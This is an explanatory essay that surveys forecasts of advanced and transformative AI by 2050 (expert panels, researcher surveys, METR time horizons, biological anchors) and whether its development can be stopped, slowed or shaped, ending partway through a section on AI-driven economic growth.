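# Will AI transform society by 2050, and can it be stopped?

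## What is being forecast for 2050, and what is said to be unstoppable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science aimed at making machines do things that take intelligence in people, such as understanding language, writing a program or planning a route. The field dates from 1956, and for most of its history each program did one narrow job. Companies now train very large models on text, images and code, and a single model can handle many kinds of task. In late 2026 the best models write working software, solve research-level mathematics problems and carry out computer tasks that would take a skilled person hours. People still set the goals and often have to step in on long tasks. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them.

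People often predict both that AI will make the world unrecognisable by the middle of the century and that nobody can prevent this. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting since 2018, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that there was a good chance the world in 2050 would differ from today's as much as today's differs from the age of hunter-gatherers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 of a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable" (quoted in Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Pessimists also say that AI cannot be stopped. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Advances in artificial intelligence will add greater velocity* wrote that "it is too late to stop it" and expected mostly misery by 2040.

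Statements like these contain four claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false:

- Very capable AI will exist by 2050.
- AI will transform society by then.
- Nobody can stop its development. This is the inevitability claim: somebody will build advanced AI whatever anyone decides.
- Nobody can shape its course, meaning which systems companies build, in what order, and how people use them.

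People commonly accept the claim about capability but reject the one about society. Cotra described a panel in New York whose moderator defined artificial general intelligence as AI that can do everything humans can, and asked who thought it would more likely than not exist by 2030. Seven or eight of the ten or so panellists raised their hands. A few questions later, eight of them also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When Cotra asked about the tension between these answers, some abandoned the moderator's definition and said that in a sense artificial general intelligence was already here.

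### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

That retreat is a reason to define the terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. Many writers use the term more loosely. Fisher and Severini, for instance, apply it to AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks, which sets no clear threshold. Others use a stricter standard, such as the one Cotra borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, under which AI must outdo every human expert, including the best virologists and programmers, at any task a person can do remotely from a computer. Superintelligence is more capable still, far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

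These terms all describe what a system can do, whereas "transformative AI" is defined by its effect on society, which is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about her research, Cotra defined it as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. At the time, the world economy was doubling about every 25 years, growing by just under 3% a year. With transformative AI, it would double every two and a half years, growing by about 32% a year.

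The world could have AGI for some time without being transformed, if firms were slow to adopt it or if physical work held everything else up. Transformation could also begin before AGI. Cotra first assumed that a transformative system would have to do almost everything a remote worker does. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) decided that a system that automated most of the work of AI research would be enough, because it would speed up the development of better systems, which could then automate the rest of science. This lower requirement is part of the reason her expected date moved closer.

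### Stopping, slowing and shaping

Stopping AI development means halting it. A moratorium is an agreed halt to a stated kind of development, for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. A slowdown means deliberately reducing how fast frontier AI becomes more capable. Shaping lets development continue but changes what companies build, in what order, or how people use it.

Any of these measures may affect development (building new models) or deployment (using them). A limit on the computing power a company may use for training affects development. A rule about which medical decisions a doctor may hand to a machine affects deployment and would not restrict the laboratories. The spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, which economists call diffusion, can take decades after its invention. Very capable AI might therefore exist in 2045 and the world of 2050 still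 look familiar.

AI could also be impossible to prevent forever and still not transform society by 2050, because regulation might delay it. In 2022 Cotra estimated about a 50% chance that transformative AI would exist by 2040. A reader who commented on her update pointed out that strict rules had held back nuclear power and human cloning, and asked what would happen if regulation delayed AI by, say, 20 years. That delay would move Cotra's 50% date from 2040 to 2060.

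The same reader noticed something about how such forecasts work. Cotra's original report did not try to model outside events that might interrupt the normal progress of research. Its dates are therefore estimates of when AI would arrive if nobody got in the way. They may be good estimates, but they cannot also serve as evidence that getting in the way would fail, since the method sets that possibility aside at the start. (Other readers replied that governments would probably not act until it was too late, which is a separate argument about politics.)

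A slowdown would not necessarily push the change past 2050. In a July 2026 interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discussed his proposal for one. Under his plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, and the period would still feel faster than any in history. People who want to speed AI up and people who fear it recommend opposite policies, but they disagree less about the speed they want than about the speed they expect. Cotra observes that those who want to speed it up tend to think society would take 50 or 100 years to absorb it, and would like to cut that to 35. Those who fear it think the upheaval could take five years, six months, or even a week, and would like to stretch it to ten years.

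Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* describes a small group of entrepreneurs and engineers at a few firms who currently decide how AI gets built, so the claim that nobody can shape AI is false if taken literally. Its defenders probably mean that competition leaves those people little real choice, or that governments and the public cannot take the decisions away from them. Either could be true, but each needs a different argument from the one for the inevitability claim.

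### Where the mid-century date comes from

People have been extrapolating technological progress towards a breaking point for over a century. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, and he later extended it to human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was the first to claim in print that it was inevitable.

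The best-known date for the singularity, 2045, comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who uses the term to mean the merging of human and machine intelligence. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) starts from Moore's Law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially. Kurzweil concedes that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off. But he argues that each technology is replaced by a successor that builds on it and improves faster, so overall progress stays exponential. He extrapolated this trend to reach 2045. He told BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* that he first predicted in 1999 that AGI would arrive in 2029, and that the experts at a Stanford conference on his prediction thought it would more likely take a hundred years.

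Later forecasters wanted firmer evidence than a curve fitted to the history of technology. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of experts and concluded that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini doubt that this freed him from Kurzweil's influence. The later survey had a response rate of 31%, and the pollsters drew about 68% of the respondents from conferences they had organised themselves, where people who took AGI seriously were bound to be over-represented.

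Cotra's "biological anchors" report, circulated in September 2020, used the cost of computing to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. It starts with an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and uses this as a guide to the size of model that could do the hardest things people do. Scaling laws, which are measured regularities linking a model's size to the data it needs, then give the amount of training required. The last step is to estimate when somebody could afford that much computing power, given the trends in hardware and in the efficiency of algorithms. The report put the probability of transformative AI at a little over 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055.

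The forecast's weak point is its use of the human brain as an anchor. In 2022 researchers found a better way to train language models, which used more data for a model of a given size. Cotra took this as a reason for a somewhat later date, because a brain-sized model would now need more data than she had assumed. This baffled some readers, who thought more efficient training should bring the date forward. Her conclusion follows if the model has to be as large as a brain, and theirs follows if it only has to be good enough, but nobody knew which condition would apply.

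Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Cotra wrote her report, brought this work to a wider public in a series of essays on why this might be the most important century in human history. The AI he had in mind, according to *Most Important Century*, the collected edition of the series, was the kind that automates scientific and technological progress. In 2021 Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, put several forecasts side by side with his own:

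| Basis of the forecast | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Only the length of the search for such AI, the effort spent and the lack of success so far | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | over 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two-thirds |

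The forecasts therefore centre on the middle of the century but range very widely. By Karnofsky's own figures, there was about a one-in-three chance that transformative AI would not arrive before 2100. The rows are also less independent than they look, because his estimate draws on the others and his foundation had produced much of the research. The survey row strictly concerns "human-level machine intelligence", and researchers who answered a differently worded question gave much later dates. Karnofsky accepted that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but he thought it would be a mistake to wait for a consensus before acting.

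Kurzweil told Science Friday in 2024 that he was sticking with 2045. In 2020 Cotra's median was about 2050, but by early 2026 she expected AI to surpass the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, says her report's original date "no longer seems plausible" but otherwise credits the report with foreseeing the present boom. Many forecasters now consider 2050 a late date rather than the expected one.

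### Transformationalists and sceptics

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, argue that such disagreements are fundamentally philosophical. They call those who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists", and divide both transformationalists and sceptics into strong and weak groups by how sure they are. Strong transformationalists such as Vinge and Kurzweil regard the change as certain. Weak ones such as Bostrom call it likely, provided that current trends continue and that superintelligence is technically possible. Weak sceptics are willing to forecast the distant future but expect progress to level off. A typical example is the physicist Theodore Modis, who has spent years disputing Kurzweil's curves. Strong sceptics think that such long-range forecasts are not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, deliberately limited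 his estimate of AI's economic effect to ten years, so his low figure is not a forecast for 2050, although it is often set against predictions for that year.

The study names three questions on which the camps divide, none of which, in its authors' view, science can settle.

One question is whether intelligence without biology is possible, and whether we could recognise it if we had built it. Philosophers such as John Searle have argued that it is not. In a forecast about society, I would give this question less weight than Fisher and Severini do, because a machine that designs a working vaccine changes medicine whether or not it understands anything.

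People also disagree about how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and how much history they should use to do it. Kurzweil traces his trend back to the Big Bang, but most academic historians and economists would not accept such a series as data.

The remaining question is whether technological progress will be exponential, steady or stagnant. Fisher and Severini describe this as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles that multiply as an economy grows more complex. If innovations multiply faster, the result is something like the singularity, and if bottlenecks do, progress stalls. Confident forecasts on both sides have failed. Adams's forecast for 2025 did not come true. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%, but the American figure is now about 92% and still rising. Kurzweil says that he and Modis differ only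 over how long the curves will take to flatten. That timing is what matters for a prediction about 2050, because AI could pass human ability before progress slows down.

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof, because they need a favourable answer to all three questions, and strong transformationalists need to be certain of each answer. This is a problem for anyone who calls the transformation inevitable, but much less of a problem for a forecaster like Cotra, who in 2022 gave transformative AI only a 60% chance of arriving by 2050.

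Fisher and Severini also conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Companies and governments that think AGI is coming anyway have a strong reason to hurry. Vinge argued in 1993 that the rewards of building superintelligent machines were so large that people would stop at nothing to be first. Fisher and Severini do not try to measure how much of the present spending on AI comes from the belief that AGI is inevitable and how much from ordinary hope of profit.

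## What do experts and forecasters expect by 2050?

Nearly all the evidence about AI in 2050 consists of people's estimates. Research groups survey specialists, forecasting websites collect predictions from volunteers, and a few teams extrapolate trends in what AI models can do. Their dates for something like human-level AI range from the late 2020s to the end of the century, and much of that spread exists because they define it differently.

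### The expert panel of spring 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Since June 2025, the Institute has run a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it asks each month to put probabilities on specific events. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and policy researchers. It launched with 339 experts, of whom 119 worked on AI policy and 76 in industry. The Institute puts the same questions to a sample of the American public and to "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

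Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the panel answered questions about AGI, for which the Institute set a demanding standard. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. (A footnote words the standard differently: the system must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, with no limit on cost.)

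Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Panellists also estimated the year this would happen, assuming it happened at all. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they consider 80% likely. The overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or roughly 40%. Similar calculations give about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

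Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose a panel had three members. Anna gives AGI a 95% chance of coming this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of coming by 2050. Ben answers 80% and 20%, and Carla 60% and 90%. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the members' own chances for 2050 are 47.5%, 16% and 54%, with a median of 47.5%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the panellists came in the same order on both questions, so that whoever was surest of AGI also expected it soonest. A roughly similar order is plausible, so the true figure is probably not far from 40%.

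The panel also forecast how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The Institute used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effects. Level 7 is for a technology of the decade, such as the credit card. Level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans.

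| Average probability for AI in 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 8 | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9 | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10 | 11% | 8.5% |
| Level 8 or higher (sum) | 70% | 65.5% |
| Level 9 or higher (sum) | 35% | 31.5% |

Experts gave a 70% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the century (level 8) by 2040, and a 35% chance that it would be at least a technology of the millennium (level 9). They gave a 30% chance that it would be at level 7 or below, where AI would matter about as much as the credit card or less. Level 9 is the nearest match to transformative AI, so the experts thought transformation by 2040 was possible but not likely. The question did not cover 2050, but the chance of reaching any given level by then should be at least as high.

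These experts gave transformation by 2040 a higher probability (35%) than AGI by 2039 (20%). The figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is a mean, which a few very confident panellists can pull upwards, and the second comes from medians. Even so, many of the experts seem to think AI could change society enormously before it met the Institute's standard for AGI.

The panel had answered the Richter question once before, in the summer of 2025. Experts then gave, on average, a 63% chance of level 8 or higher and a 32% chance of level 9 or higher. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Individual forecasts changed much more than these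 averages. Over nine months, 15% of the returning experts and superforecasters raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

### Harms, benefits and restrictions

Later in the spring, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Many airliner crashes kill more than 50 people, so a panellist could expect such an event without expecting AI to transform society.

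The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 1% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and a 5% chance if it progressed rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the panel also forecast gains that rapid progress could bring, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

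Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Blocking a release is a much smaller step than halting development. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released them. Panellists who expected a restriction only later argued that companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how a product is used rather than whether it is released.

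### Surveys of AI researchers

Unlike the Institute, which chose its panellists, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, invites everyone who has recently published at leading AI conferences. It has run four of these surveys since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest, which was conducted in December 2024 but published only in 2026, so the newest large survey of the field predates nearly two years of progress.

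In a survey, some researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could take over every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives the latest dates for both questions and the earlier dates for tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 figure for occupations, a median of 100 years.

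| Round | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2116 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Researchers' forecast of when machines will surpass people at every task moved 19 years earlier over eight years. Most of that change came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. By these numbers, the typical researcher thinks this is more likely than not to happen before 2050.

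Yet the same survey puts the automation of every occupation 56 years later. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to fill every job. The survey paper gives no definite reason for such a large gap, but suggests that the different definitions and wording may explain part of it. Respondents may have thought of jobs such as priest or judge, in which people might insist on a human. They may also not have had a settled view, so that "every task" prompted them to think about technical progress and "every occupation" about society. Under either explanation, 2042 alone does not represent the researchers' forecast of a transformed world.

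Well before the current AI boom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Across these surveys, the expected date has stayed the same or moved closer over time, contrary to the common joke that human-level AI is always decades away.

### Shorter forecasts and METR's time horizon

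Forecasters who follow AI closely tend to give earlier dates. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities and revise them as news arrives, the forecast in late July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The two questions use different definitions, and each had at least 1,800 forecasters.

Many of the short-timeline forecasts draw on measurements by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR tests models on software tasks and measures each task's length by how long it takes skilled people. It then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by others are about four months.

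If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, it would soon grow from a day's work to a month's. A month's work is about 21 times as long as an eight-hour day, so this would take between four and five doublings. That is about a year and a half if each doubling takes four months, or two and a half years if each takes seven.

The Forecasting Research Institute had its panel predict the same measure. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030. The median superforecaster expected 8 hours by 2028. Each of the experts' two steps is a little more than one doubling, but they allowed about eight months for the first and at least three years for the second. They probably extrapolated the trend for the near question and answered the distant one cautiously, though they may have had a reason to expect a sharp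 slowdown from 2027. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to what the experts had expected by December.

METR could say only that the same model, Claude Mythos, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. This horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time. To estimate it, METR needs enough tasks of about that length, and it had few that would take a person more than two working days. It calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to build because somebody has to pay skilled people to carry them out for comparison.

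The horizon is also hard to interpret, as the AI Futures Project found. This group, whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, produced the scenario *AI 2027*. It uses a model to predict when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The group thinks AI research could speed up greatly after that point. It originally used METR's horizon to estimate how capable an automated coder would have to be. But nobody knew which horizon corresponds to one, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagreed about whether the horizon would double faster over time.

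In 2026 the group therefore started to give more weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that the uplift is now 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Counting from summer 2026, that points to spring 2028.

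The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. When asked in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. If the true uplift today were 1.2, the same calculation would give a date of spring 2029, about a year later. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to ten has a larger effect, moving the date to early 2030.

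Kokotajlo found it striking that he got much the same date by extrapolating AI companies' revenue, the horizon and the uplift. But he had guessed the uncertain quantities in each calculation himself, and the group concedes that its members may have unconsciously favoured answers they already believed. The group also compared events with *AI 2027* and judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Brendan Halstead, also a forecaster in the group, is more cautious. With his estimates, the model gives a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowers to 60% and 80% to allow for mistakes in the model.

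Individual forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares successive forecasts from about a dozen people and the Metaculus community. During 2025, most of those who changed their dates moved them later, including Kokotajlo and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because their current forecast should already account for foreseeable news. Revisions that swing with each year's model releases suggest that some forecasters give the latest models too much weight.

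### Wording and recruitment

A dispute over the Institute's panel showed how much forecasts can depend on the way a question is asked. In its first survey, in 2025, the panel considered three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Critics complained that the survey had no suitable answer for somebody who expected less progress than that. One of the researchers replied that panellists were to pick the scenario that best matched their view, so they could pick the slow one even if they expected slower progress, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

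A stronger objection was that the Institute had misreported what its experts predicted. It said they gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but it had asked them what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. An expected share of the vote does not measure how likely an outcome is. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win, and a panellist could be sure of slow progress and still expect some colleagues to vote for "rapid". The Institute defended asking for predicted votes, which let it reward accurate answers to a vague question, but it corrected its report.

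The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake, because panellists gave a probability that a majority would agree. But the outcome still depends on a vote, and people who look at the same systems disagree about whether they are AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. On that looser standard, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, although 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to learn much from about the profession, but the results show how much a forecast date can depend on the definition.

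The wording of a question affects forecasts most when the probability is small. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage. When they were asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and shown everyday risks such as lightning strikes for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million.

Who takes part may also skew the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. For its latest round, as Portfolio reports, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. The survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its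 names. If the people closest to the newest models expect faster progress, the survey's forecast dates could be too late. Grace has argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. Her team checked the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates.

Respondents' professions may affect their answers less than one would expect. In the panel's first three surveys, the Institute compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on every suitable question. It found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. All four groups could still share a bias, for example because the respondents are more interested in AI than their colleagues are.

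### The record so far

Forecasts about AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have often been too cautious. In late 2025 the panel predicted scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%. The Institute had earlier found that both experts and superforecasters also tended to be too cautious about three other benchmarks.

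A reader of that report noticed that the 33% was five problems out of 15. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total, so the advance was a couple of extra problems. FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, is a clearer case. In 2025, only 23% of the experts predicted that AI would saturate it, or solve nearly all of it, by the end of 2030. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

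These misses suggest that the panel's dates for AI capability may be too late. They are a weaker reason to change its forecasts for society, because AI can solve exam problems without anyone reorganising a hospital or a ministry. Some predictions have instead been too early. In December 2024, Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which did not happen.

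Forecasts several decades ahead have no comparable track record, since hardly any modern ones have reached their target dates. The older examples are discouraging. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that could be settled fairly soon, and nobody has shown that they can forecast as well for 2047. Their agreement with the experts is therefore weak evidence that the experts are right, particularly as both groups read much the same news.

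### A forecast of less than 1%

Not everyone who worked the problem out in detail arrived at mid-century. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, entered a competition run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Both authors worked on AI, Sanders at OpenAI, and both thought AGI likely in the end. They took the competition's standard to mean AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale by 2043. This included physical work, so robots had to be cheap as well. They then listed ten conditions and estimated the chance of each, supposing that the others before it had held:

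| Condition to be met by 2043 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| A huge expansion of chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
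| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

One objection is that a long enough list of conditions makes anything look unlikely. Ten conditions at 80% each multiply to 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this themselves, and say their figure would be too low if they had overlooked other routes to the same result, or had estimated each condition without assuming that the previous ones held. The second mistake is easy to make because the conditions are related. If AI could already learn any job quickly, for example, investors would invest heavily in chips, power stations and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they allowed for this, and would otherwise have given those steps much lower chances.

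The lowest number on the list, 16%, depends on an assumption that later work has weakened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their estimate of running costs on the amount of computation a human brain performs, as Cotra did in her biological anchors report. They judged that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. To meet the cost target, AI would have to do a person's work with about a thousandth of the brain's computation, which they thought possible but unlikely. If AI doesn't need as much computation as a brain, the 16% is too low, but raising it to 100% would raise their final estimate only to 2.5%. Their forecast differs from others mostly because they set a much higher standard than, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute. An AI system that outperformed professionals at every desk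 job but cost five times their wages would meet the Institute's definition but not the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also gave a 30% chance that regulation would derail transformative AGI even after the technical obstacles were overcome, because they thought governments would act once people feared for their jobs and security. The AI Futures Project sets this possibility aside by predicting what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, and AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that science continued without disruption. The Forecasting Research Institute set no such condition in its question about AGI, so its figure of roughly 40% by 2050 should already allow for whatever chance the panellists saw of a deliberate slowdown.

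## How much could AI raise economic growth by 2050?

A technology that transformed society would probably show up in economic growth, the yearly rise in the value of what people produce. Small differences in the growth rate become enormous ones by mid-century:

| Growth per year | Output doubles every | Output in 2050, as a multiple of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 5% | 14 years | 3.2 |
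| 10% | 7 years | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 540 |

Each row of this table is close to some published estimate of growth with advanced AI. Measured output leaves out much of what people get for free, so AI could change daily life more than it changes the growth rate. But people would notice if the economy doubled every two or three years.

### The case for explosive growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) examined whether explosive growth, defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year, could happen by 2100. That growth rate would be about the same tenfold acceleration that Cotra used to define transformative AI.

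Steady growth is fairly recent. Over the past 10,000 years growth sped up greatly, and Davidson explains this with a feedback loop. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. The loop broke when richer societies began to have fewer children. Extra output still paid for machines and research, but it no longer led to more workers.

If AI did the work of people, greater output could again lead to more workers, who would raise output further. Doubling both the workers and the machines in an economy doubles output, because a second factory with its own staff produces as much as the first. Doubling only the machines adds less, because there are no extra workers to run them. That limit disappears if output can pay for artificial workers as well as machines. Better ideas then raise output further, because both factories can use the same idea, and the extra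 output pays for still more workers and machines.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an economy invests a fifth of its output, owns machines and buildings worth two and a half years of output, and loses 5% of them to wear each year. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) uses these values in its model of the American economy. Investment adds 8% to the stock each year, so the stock grows by 3% after wear. If the machines need no workers, output grows by 3% too. Now suppose that better ideas make each machine five times as productive. Investing a fifth of output then adds 40% a year to the stock, which grows by 35% after wear, so growth becomes explosive even though nobody saves a larger share of their income.

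The argument therefore depends on ideas continuing to improve. Economists often describe how researchers produce ideas with an equation from the 1990s, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI:

new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, L^λ ÷ A^β. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, growth slows as technology improves. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research.

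If AI does the research, research effort can grow along with technology. If effort grows in proportion to A^γ, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(γλ − β), which rises over time only if γλ is greater than β. In other words, each advance must speed up research more than it slows it down by making the next advance harder to find. Under this equation, an intelligence explosion might not happen even if AI did all the research, contrary to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring one about.

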